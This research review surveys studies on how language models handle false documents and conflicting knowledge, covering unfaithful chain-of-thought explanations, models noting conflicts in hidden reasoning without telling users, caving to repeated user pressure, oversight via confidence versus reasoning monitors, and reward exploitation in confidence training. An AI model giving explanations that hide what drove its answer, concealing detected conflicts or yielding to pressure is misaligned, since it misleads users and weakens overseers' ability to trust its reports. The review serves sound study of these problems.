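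Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. To test this, they sampled many explanations for the same question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. Sampling more explanations hardly raised this chance when the hint was a mark beside an option or a tag in the question's data.

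They also found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to recall facts that favour the professor's answer, and those facts might then determine the model's answer. The written reasoning would be a real cause of the answer, but the reader would not learn why the model recalled those facts and not others.

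The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is sound, but it is of limited help to a user who reads one explanation rather than sixteen. Someone who asks how a model resolved a contradiction wants to know which source prevailed and why, so an explanation that omits this doesn't answer the question.

Researchers have also found unfaithful explanations without planting anything in the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. In other pairs,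 models gave the same film different release dates, which supported the same answer to both questions. By the researchers' criteria, 13.49% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) extends this approach with counterfactual experiments, which change a situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. The experiments also revealed reasoning that contained no false statements but left out important parts of a decision.

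### Opposite answers, similar explanations

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata compared the explanations models give for opposite answers when new information contradicts what they know. The study used 200 factual questions, 100 about subjects with many Wikipedia page views and 100 about obscure ones, each with a plausible false answer. It tested six models but lists eight, because it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking both on and off.

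| Condition | Questions | What the model saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Famous subjects | Its own earlier answer, then a user's message citing a source for the false answer |
| 2 | Obscure subjects | The same as condition 1 |
| 3 | All | The false document and an instruction to answer only from it |
| 4 | All | The false document, a warning that it might contain errors and an instruction to use its own knowledge |

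In every condition, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer. Jeripity Venkata looked for obscure questions on which the same model followed the false document in one of conditions 2 and 4 and rejected it in the other. There were 71 of these flip pairs.

Before comparing the explanations, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". A small language model then turned each explanation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content would get similar lists. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.784 for explanations of opposite answers, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for explanations of the same answer. Explanations of unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

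In one flip pair, the question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the false answer was "politician". Both of Claude's explanations said that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer who helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught the guitar. In condition 2, Claude added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the false source. In condition 4, it said that "politician" did not fit what it knew, and rejected that answer. The similarity between the two explanations was 0.916.

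GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations clearly changed with its answers. In condition 2 its reasoning included specific facts, such as a birth in Hattfjelldal, Norway, while in condition 4 it wrote that it had no specific knowledge. Its 12 flip pairs account for about two thirds of the small difference between the averages, 0.784 and 0.817.

In flip pairs from models with a reasoning trace, the two traces were less similar to each other (0.709) than the two visible explanations were (0.787). The visible explanations may therefore hide some of the difference between the traces, but this result comes mainly from Gemini's 13 pairs. Claude's seven pairs showed no such gap.

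### Should the explanations have been more different?

One could reply that the explanations should be similar. Claude knew the same things about Seki in both conditions, and only the instructions and the presence of its earlier answer had changed. A faithful explanation would therefore repeat the same facts and differ in its reason for trusting one source over the other, which might take up only a sentence.

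The measurement was also poorly suited to finding that sentence. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are the most likely to indicate which source the model followed. The remaining text was mostly biography, and two texts about the same astronomer will score as similar even if they disagree about whether he was a politician.

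Lower similarity would not have been a good sign either. If Claude had invented a political career for Seki when it followed the false source, its two explanations would have been less alike, but the one following the false source would have been worse than if it had kept the facts the same. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same failure in models that changed a film's release date to suit their answer.

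Neither explanation in the Seki pair, however, includes why Claude treated the possibility of a second man with the same name differently. That possibility was just as open in condition 4, but Claude gave it no weight there. A reader who knew only the shared facts could not have predicted which answer Claude would give. The likely cause is the change in instructions, which Claude didn't mention in either explanation. A better test would restore the removed phrases, change one thing at a time, such as the warning or the visible earlier answer, and check whether Claude's explanation includes whatever changed the outcome.

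### What the confidence ratings added

The confidence ratings partly predicted what the models would do. On the obscure questions in condition 2, each additional point of confidence reduced the odds of following the false document by about 38%, so one more point would lower a 50% chance of following it to 38%. Popularity predicted resistance to documents in Jeripity Venkata's earlier experiment, but among these obscure subjects it predicted neither confidence nor the final decision.

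Confidence was much more weakly correlated with actual knowledge, measured by whether the model had answered correctly before seeing any document. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. If models knew half the facts and gave high ratings half the time, this correlation would mean high ratings for 57% of the known facts and 43% of the unknown ones. Confidence correlated more strongly with fame across all 200 questions because models tended to say "5" for famous subjects and "3" for obscure ones.

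Claude seemed to be an exception. Across all conditions, the other six entries followed the document more often when they were less confident, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.23 between confidence and following it. Claude's correlation was −0.02 with thinking off and 0.01 with it on. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to opposite patterns in two conditions. In condition 2, Claude followed the document mostly when its confidence was low, but in condition 4 it often followed the false document with high confidence, although the prompt had told it to use its own knowledge. These patterns would cancel out in the overall correlation, and the ratings would reflect the instructions more than the model's knowledge.

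This explanation does not fit the study's other figures well. When Jeripity Venkata combined conditions 2 and 4 for the obscure questions, Claude's correlation was −0.59, so the two patterns cannot have cancelled out there. The near-zero figure also includes the famous questions and condition 3, in which models followed the document about 98% of the time and their ratings reflected confidence in the document. A model could therefore give a "5" when rejecting the document in one condition and when following it in another. GPT-4o's correlation also shrank, from −0.73 to −0.23, when the calculation included these other cases. Claude's relationship may still reverse on famous questions, but Jeripity Venkata gives no separate correlation to confirm this.

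### Monitoring confidence instead of arguments

Jeripity Venkata concludes that people overseeing a model should monitor its expressed confidence rather than its arguments. The Seki pair doesn't fit this advice well, because Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times even though its answers differed. A reader could suspect the difference from the sentence about a possible second Seki, but not from the rating.

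The final answer already shows whether the model followed the document, so an overseer mainly needs to check whether that answer is right rather than predict the model's decision. Every document in this study was false, so following one was always a mistake. With correct documents, a model might give a low confidence rating when it justifiably changes its mind, and an alarm based on low confidence would flag that too. Jeripity Venkata also recommends checking cases where a model follows a document with high confidence, but an overseer who doesn't know which documents are false would then have to check a large share of ordinary searches.

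Several features of the design weaken the case further:

- **Few flip pairs.** The 71 pairs are spread over eight entries, with between 3 and 13 each, and all concern obscure subjects. Claude also ran at a setting that makes its replies more random, so some of its flips may be chance.
- **A coarse scale.** Gemini chose 5 in 91% of its responses, which leaves an overseer little to distinguish.
- **A fixed order.** The rating always came after the reasoning, which may already have settled on an answer. The rating could then describe that decision and not the knowledge behind it, much as Kumaran found that stated confidence tracked commitment better than correctness.
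- **No intervention.** Nobody changed a rating to see whether the answer would change, so the correlations don't establish that confidence influenced the decision.

The analysis excluded answers that matched neither the correct answer nor the false one. Most of these were hedges or invented third answers, and in condition 2 they made up between 22% and 51% of each model's answers. On obscure questions, the average rating was 2.98 when models followed the document, 3.70 for these answers and 4.42 when models rejected the document, so including the excluded answers preserves the pattern. But the exclusions left only about 360 of roughly 800 possible comparisons for the flip pairs, so the similarity result covers only cases where the model gave the correct or the false answer both times.

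A written explanation can reveal errors that a confidence score cannot. Among Llama 4 Maverick's answers that agreed with a false document, a keyword detector flagged 15.2% for claiming to know the false information independently of the document. A manual check suggests the true figure is nearer 9%. In one case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. No such village exists, which a reader could have discovered by checking a map. The explanation was also wrong about the source of the answer, which came from the document.

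The source that the reasoning favored also reliably predicted the answer. Among 2,263 answers that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. An overseer can therefore usually tell from the reasoning which source the model followed, even if the reasoning doesn't explain why the model chose it.

There is better evidence that reading the full reasoning adds little to reading the answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that models had tailored to a planted preference. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, but not detectably when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more in both cases.

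Jeripity Venkata's advice should be tested with the same kind of comparison for knowledge conflicts. One monitor would see the question, document and answer, a second would also see the stated confidence, and a third would see the reasoning instead of the confidence. If the test included both right and wrong documents, it would show whether the confidence or the reasoning better helps a monitor find wrong answers.

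## Evidence from realistic tasks and public chatbots

In many of the experiments so far, researchers asked the model a direct question, and in some they warned it that a page might be wrong or that somebody disagreed. At work, people more often paste in a document and ask the model to turn it into something else. If the document is wrong, the user probably doesn't know, and nothing in the request points to the error. The model has to notice the contradiction and decide whether to mention it.

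### False documents in ordinary requests

Luo and colleagues built such requests for five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They began with 150 difficult exam questions in health, psychology and economics. A language model judged that 142 of these had a wrong option that a reader could mistake for the truth. The researchers then kept the 86 questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A model that accepted a false document could therefore usually have answered correctly without it.

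One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins, inaudible heart sounds and normal breath sounds. The correct next step is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false documents recommended draining the space around the lungs. In the low-stakes version, the user asked for help expanding personal study notes. In the high-stakes version, the user wanted to update an emergency department's trauma protocol, which other people would rely on as vetted.

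Each false claim appeared as a three-sentence LinkedIn-style post, an encyclopedia-style article with at least five citations, and a formal paper with at least eight references. The model that wrote the underlying text wasn't told whether the answer it was defending was correct. It also wrote matching documents for the correct answers as a baseline.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies and the reasoning traces separately. The examples in this table show how its scoring scheme works when a user wants a clinic leaflet based on the false knuckle page.

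| Behaviour | When it could count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Always | A finished leaflet, with or without caveats |
| Conflict detection | Always | A remark that the page's main claim contradicts what is known |
| Proposing an alternative | Only if the model refused | An offer to write about established causes of arthritis |
| Correction | Only if it complied | A leaflet with the correct claim and the evidence for it |
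| Explicit attribution | Only if it complied | "According to the page you supplied…" |
| Preserving the reader's agency | Only if it complied | A pointer to the X-ray survey, so that readers can check |

### Silent and flagged adoption

Before these tasks, Luo and colleagues ran a multiple-choice test on a separate, smaller sample, which also included questions from two older conflict benchmarks. The model read a false document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then chose an answer. This procedure is close to the "explain, then answer" instruction for the knuckle page.

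Only about a third of the justifications flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 flagged it most often, and the other four models were well behind. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer most often. Asking for reasons did not ensure that the models told the user about the conflict, but the test had no version without the request, so it can't show whether asking helped.

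A model silently adopts the false claim if it answers "yes" after reading the knuckle page and doesn't mention any disagreement. The adoption is flagged if the model says that most research finds no link but still answers "yes". Silent adoption was more common. Flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, at least gives the user a reason to check.

Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but they sorted answers by what the visible justification contained. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in their justifications. In some cases of silent adoption, the model must therefore have noted the conflict in its trace without telling the user. Claude, however, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its traces, so an overseer who read only the traces would have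 missed conflicts that it disclosed to the user.

All five models kept the correct answer more often when they flagged the conflict. Flagging may help a model resist falsehoods, but it may instead result from the decision to contradict a page, since the model then needs to explain why. The quality of the document could also affect both flagging and accuracy. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest flags. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that asks models to flag conflicts in a random half of the cases.

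### Stakes, register and plausibility

In the realistic tasks, Luo and colleagues expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less and flag more when the stakes were higher, when the false document looked more credible, and when the subject was health rather than economics. None of the five models did this consistently.

Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high. Models flagged errors about equally often at high and low stakes, and these two flagged the most at both. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. When GPT-5.4 and Qwen refused, they were much more likely to propose an alternative if the stakes were high.

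Sonnet 5 was also the only model whose compliance depended much on register, and it complied less as the documents became more formal. This may be mainly because the more formal documents were longer and gave the model more invented detail to object to. In the stab-wound example, the post has 120 words and the article 581. All the models attributed claims less explicitly as the register became more formal, so a reader of a long protocol would find it harder to tell which claims came from the document.

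The expectation about credibility is debatable. If formal papers are right more often than social media posts, then by Bayes' rule a model should trust them more. Luo and colleagues reason instead from the harm that a false but credible document can do. The two views conflict over refusal, but both are compatible with disclosure, since a model can give a formal paper more weight and still mention that it contradicts what the model knows.

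A claim's plausibility mattered more than its presentation. The five models rated the article-style documents from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). From the lowest rating to the highest, flagging fell from nearly all replies to about 25%, and compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%. Flagging fell in every model, but the rise in compliance came almost entirely from Sonnet 5. Wu and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models. The falsehoods that models leave unflagged are therefore mostly plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

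A rating of 3, the top of the scale, means that the models considered a supposedly false document true. They may have been fooled, or the document may have drifted towards a defensible claim, leaving little to flag. Experts would have to read the documents to tell which. Sometimes a model rated a document as fully plausible but raised a conflict when a user asked it to work with the same text. Asking a model whether a document is plausible can therefore miss a contradiction that the model would raise during a task.

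The scoring scheme also affects the comparison between models. A manual review of 74 refusals found that about 60% arose from concerns about clinical accuracy, and some of the replies included a corrected draft. Refusing and offering a corrected draft may be the best possible reply, but the scheme counts it only as a refusal because corrections count only when the model complies. GPT-5.4's lead in corrections partly reflects that rule. The judge was a language model made by the same company as Sonnet 5. The studies of planted hints also found that rates of this kind can change greatly with the scoring method.

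### Asking for disclosure

Luo and colleagues gave the models no system message and did not test whether an instruction to report contradictions would reduce silent adoption. Tests of the conflict-checking instructions described earlier used short questions and mostly measured whether the final answer was right.

The closest evidence from a writing task comes from *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), which tested whether permission to refuse changed how models responded to requests for misleading messages about medicines. The requests made no sense because the brand and generic names in them referred to the same drug, and the models could match such names almost perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt mentioned that they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 and GPT-4o rejected 31, but Llama models hardly changed. Reminding the models to recall the relevant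 facts first helped GPT-4 and Llama most, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it.

These models are old, and they were given permission to refuse but were not asked to disclose conflicts. A test of disclosure would also need to include correct documents, to measure how often models report a conflict where there is none. Models occasionally did so in Luo and colleagues' baseline, and an instruction to look for contradictions could make this more common.

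### Pressure in conversation

False information also reaches chatbots through remarks that users make in passing. In an audit called HAUNT, described by WXXI News in *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026), researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in three steps. Each model wrote true and false statements about a film or book, judged them in a separate conversation, and then received its own false statements in a user's message. One such message, quoted in the researchers' account for Stuff (2026), begins "For me, I really love the scene where…" and describes a scene that does not exist. The models often accepted claims that they had earlier judged false. In the third step, as in Luo and colleagues' tasks, nobody asked the models whether the claim was true.

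Other researchers have tested models by repeating or escalating a false claim. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes a study of seven models, all since superseded, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026), the models affirmed a falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses when a user kept restating it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least vulnerable and GPT-3.5 the most. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which fits the earlier evidence that models are less likely to abandon well-known facts.

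These rates are per response. If every response had the same independent risk of affirming a falsehood, a user who repeated one ten times would get at least one affirmation in 73% of conversations with the worst model and 0.8% with the best. The true figures depend on whether the failures cluster in a few conversations. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement from one reply to the next. Sensible weighing of evidence would not produce that pattern, because a person who repeats a claim adds almost no evidence after the first time.

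Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. A model that changed its answer whenever someone questioned it would get the same score, so researchers need to question each model on both right and wrong answers to measure whether it keeps the right ones and corrects the wrong ones.

### The climate report

UNESCO and University College London presented a much less favourable result at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and finally with fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026)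 reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, which was simple disagreement. If the fall in accuracy covers the whole sequence of challenges and every challenged answer was right at the start, then the first objection overturned roughly 25 to 28 answers in every 100, and the two later stages together overturned about 7. The reversals at the first objection are hard to defend, because disagreement alone is evidence only that one user holds another view.

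However, disagreement always came first in the sequence, before the most weakly held answers had been abandoned, so the results do not show that it is more persuasive than fabricated evidence. Comparing the kinds of pressure would require testing each in separate conversations.

The report is also relevant to whether models can weigh a page that contradicts what they know. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The top models scored only 71% to 77% on a harder task, judging whether given evidence supports or undermines a scientific claim. A model can therefore know the right answer and still misjudge a study cited against that answer. If asked for an explanation, it would then give a mistaken assessment of the evidence.

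The pressure test cannot show which current chatbots are most at risk. The report gives no results by model for this test and names only two of the 15 models, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. Illingworth tried three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that every public chatbot loses a third of its correct answers.

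### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so the best a model could do was keep its answer. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) reports what happened when researchers challenged four systems over three rounds on 237 exam questions, whether or not the first answer was right. In this table, the number of answers that were right at first is calculated from the other counts.

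| System | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 | 43 (21%) | 10 (31%) | 172 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 192 | 38 (20%) | 17 (38%) | 171 |
| GPT-4o | 166 | 41 (25%) | 18 (25%) | 143 |
| Sider Fusion | 142 | 27 (19%) | 25 (26%) | 140 |

Three of the four chatbots were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they were not changing answers at random. All four still ended with fewer correct answers, which is likely when most first answers are right. Gemini's score fell the most, partly because it started with the highest score.

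Models seem to stick to the correct answer more reliably when the myth is widely debunked, at least when the user only states a belief. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026), all the models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected eleven vaccine myths even when the user appeared to be a convinced believer, though their replies to believers were harder to read. The knuckle myth is more like these myths than like an obscure fact, so a chatbot might well resist a user who believes it. But a belief stated at the outset puts less pressure on a model than objections to an answer it has already given.

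### Memories with no single right answer

Assistants increasingly store what they learn about a user and consult it months later. These memories can contradict one another without any of them being false. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 541 such cases involving 40 invented people. The model learned nothing about these people in training, so the contradictions are entirely within the information it is given, unlike in the knowledge conflicts above.

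There are three kinds of cases. In 193, a preference depends on the situation, such as how to reach a colleague who communicates differently in different work settings. In 121, a habit, such as a sleep schedule, keeps changing. In the remaining 227, sources disagree. For instance, a written policy requires people to file insurance claims individually, but somebody has verbally allowed an exception that nobody has confirmed is valid. The user's request always omits the detail that would decide the matter and never mentions a conflict.

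Since no single answer is correct, Yang and colleagues scored whether the assistant noticed the conflict, reasoned about its cause, expressed suitable confidence, asked for the missing information and stayed faithful to the stored memories. Even when five models received all the relevant memories directly, they were better at recognising a conflict than at adjusting their recommendation or asking a useful question. This resembles flagged adoption, where a model notices a problem but does not respond suitably. For the insurance claim, a suitable response would be to get the exception confirmed in writing before relying on it.

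In a second version of the test, a memory system had to extract the memories itself from about 65 sessions of conversation per person. These systems often kept the facts but lost their situation, date or source. For example, a note that claims can be filed together is misleading if it omits that this came from an unconfirmed verbal exception. Asking a model for confidence or reasons cannot recover a source that the memory system has discarded, so the model may appear overconfident when the fault occurred before it read anything.

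Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a response. Fixed rules, such as always selecting one memory or always using a cautious template, did poorly. They propose asking the model to work out what is unresolved and then choose an action before it writes the reply. It can commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask a question, postpone the decision or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. This form of elicitation uses the model's account of the conflict to determine what it does next, and allows more useful responses than a choice between answering and abstaining.

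## Training models to report confidence and weigh contradictions

Llama-3-8B had useful information about which of its answers were right, but used it poorly when prompted to reason about its confidence. Training can improve a model's reasoning or its confidence reports. It requires questions with known answers, and the mix of right and wrong documents supplied with those questions affects what the model learns.

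### Learning to prefer the argument for the right source

Huang and colleagues trained Llama with a method they call Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO), which works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a document, and the researchers check the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, they give the model a document with the correct one. If it is right, they give the model a false document.
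3. They tell the model truthfully which source is right and ask it to explain why. This explanation becomes the preferred text.
4. They then lie to the model about which source is right and ask for an explanation again. This becomes the rejected text.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. An added term also raises the probability of the preferred text directly.

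After training, the model has to choose between sources without being told which is right. On the question about Richard Daley, it again recalled his years as mayor of Chicago, but this time it wrote that the document conflicted with them and answered "Chicago" instead of "Philadelphia". It also wrote that the document "attempts to deceive", which it had no way to check. It may have learned to make such claims from explanations it wrote after being told that a document was false.

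The table shows averages over the six question sets.

| Method (Llama-3-8B) | Right documents | Wrong documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0 |
| Explicit reasoning, by prompt alone | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7 |
| Explicit reasoning after CR-DPO | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4 |

Training improved accuracy with both right and wrong documents, so it did more than make the model favour its memory. The trained model resisted wrong documents about as well as the threshold rule did and made better use of right ones. Direct use would still be more accurate if more than about 77% of the documents were right.

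The evidence that this skill carries over to new questions is weaker. On FreshQA and ClashEval, the two sets that Huang and colleagues left out of training, the trained model scored an average of 5.9 points higher than the prompt alone. But the prompt alone had scored lower than direct use on both sets, and the trained model beat direct use by only 2.7 points on FreshQA and 0.4 on ClashEval.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, starting from a simpler version with one pair of explanations per question. Training the model to answer without written reasoning lowered the average score by 7.5 points. Training it to imitate the preferred explanations, without the rejected ones for comparison, lowered the score by 5.5 points. In a version trained on TriviaQA alone, explanations written by GPT-4o led to a score 1.7 points lower than Llama's own explanations did. Huang and colleagues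 attribute this to GPT-4o's use of facts that Llama hasn't learned, which trains Llama to assert facts beyond its own knowledge.

The written reasoning therefore helps, but it may not be faithful. In steps 3 and 4, the model defends a conclusion someone else chose, and the training doesn't check whether the stated reasons determine the model's later answers.

### Reinforcing an answer the page would suppress

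In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. This can fail when the model reads a persuasive false page. If the model answers "yes" to the knuckle question every time it sees the page, all its answers are equally wrong, so training has no better answer to reinforce.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method called Knowledgeable-R1 that addresses this problem. The model answers each question both with and without the page. The method then takes the answers written without the page, calculates how probable they would be with the page in view, and scores them in one pool with the answers written with it:

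advantage = (reward − average reward in the pool) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model gives four answers with the page and four without it. All four with the page say "yes" and get a reward of 0, while three of the four without it say "no" and get a reward of 1. The remaining answer says "yes" and gets 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each "no" has an advantage of about +1.3 and each "yes" about −0.8. Training then makes "no" more probable even when the model is given the page. If only the four answers with the page were used, every advantage would be zero because their rewards are equal.

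When a page is right, answers from memory usually score worse, so training on helpful pages discourages them. To keep training from eliminating these answers, the method shrinks their negative advantages, sometimes to a hundredth of their size. This deliberately biases training towards answering from memory.

On one set of questions with false documents, the trained model answered 37.3% correctly, compared with 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with documents. The original model, prompted without this training, scored 8.1% with the false documents and 25.8% with no document, so the trained model did better with a false document than the original did with none. One likely reason is that the method also rewards correct answers given without a document, which may have improved recall. The altered documents could also have contained clues. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the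 documents were entirely correct.

The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so the model isn't rewarded for telling the user that the page was wrong or for stating its confidence.

### Why a Brier penalty favours truthful confidence

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty known as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

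reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has read the knuckle page and its answer, "no", has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
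| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model earns the most by reporting its true confidence of 60%. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's choice of q affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p.

A model that reports the true probability p that its answer is right scores p² on average, so its best choice is the answer most likely to be right. If "no" has a 60% chance of being right and "yes" has a 40% chance, "no" scores 0.36 on average and "yes" scores 0.16. Giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence avoids the penalty but scores 0.

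Other penalties that favour truthful confidence can fail this test. With a logarithmic penalty, the 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average even with truthful confidence, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit poorly designed rewards on practical question sets. Accuracy was lower than with training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions, where the logarithmic penalty would score deliberate mistakes above truthful answers.

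### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in a third of cases one of the two needed paragraphs was missing, and in another third both were. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated how confident it was. The researchers also tested it on six other question sets.

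| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

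After ordinary training, the calibration error equalled the share of wrong answers, as it would if a model always stated 100% confidence. The Brier penalty made the stated confidence informative while barely reducing accuracy. For knowledge conflicts, the improvement in AUROC matters most because it also held on the other datasets, where the calibration error was still 0.21.

The paragraphs in this experiment were incomplete or irrelevant, not false, so it is unknown whether the model would become less confident after reading a convincing falsehood. Adding false pages to the training data would probably help, but the model would then learn how often pages are right in that data. If 95% of them were right, training would reward high confidence in a page's answer, and the model would be overconfident when used with a less reliable search tool.

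The reward also trains only one confidence number, which the model states after reading everything. Weighing the page against what the model already knew would still require asking again without the page. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses two numbers, the model's confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. Separating them could help when a model reasons correctly from a false page, but neither is its confidence before reading.

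### Teaching a small model from repeated answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to report confidence well by trial and error. Calculating suitable percentages in advance and training the model to state them takes less compute. Cacioli tried this with a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in a preregistered study of April 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and was right on 57.2%.

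Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 other trivia questions ten times and counted the right answers. Ten right answers gave a target confidence of 95%, none gave 5%, and the rest fell in between. Cacioli planned to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct, so that it wouldn't learn from false answers.

The plan failed. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules required stopping. The model had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times. The filter removed all 729, so nearly every remaining target was close to 95% and the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

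Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. This repair was not preregistered.

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy | Replies with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Filtered questions (as planned) | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All questions (repair) | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages scored only 0.501, so the improvement came from matching the percentages to the questions. The repaired model also did better than a measure based on its token probabilities before training, which scored 0.701.

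The repaired model used only two ratings, 95% and 5%. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so the ratings separated good answers from bad ones but were not well calibrated. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions, which suggests that the false answers in the second training set were not the main cause of the drop.

The title's "self-consistency" is misleading, because the targets came from using an answer key to count correct answers, not from measuring whether the ten answers agreed. A model that repeats the knuckle myth ten times is perfectly consistent, yet this method would give it a target of 5%. This is an advantage because training can lower the model's confidence in its misconceptions. But using the answer key also explains why the ten-answer signal had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999, so comparing the model's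 stated confidence with that signal is not a fair way to measure how much information the model lost when it learned to state a single number.

The repaired model also scored 77.4% on a multiple-choice test, up from 54.2%, while the control scored 56.1%. This comparison is weak because the scoring program could parse only 66 of the control's 498 replies. The control's score must cover those 66 alone, since even if all of them were correct, they would make up only 13% of the 498. A change in answer format could explain much of the difference.

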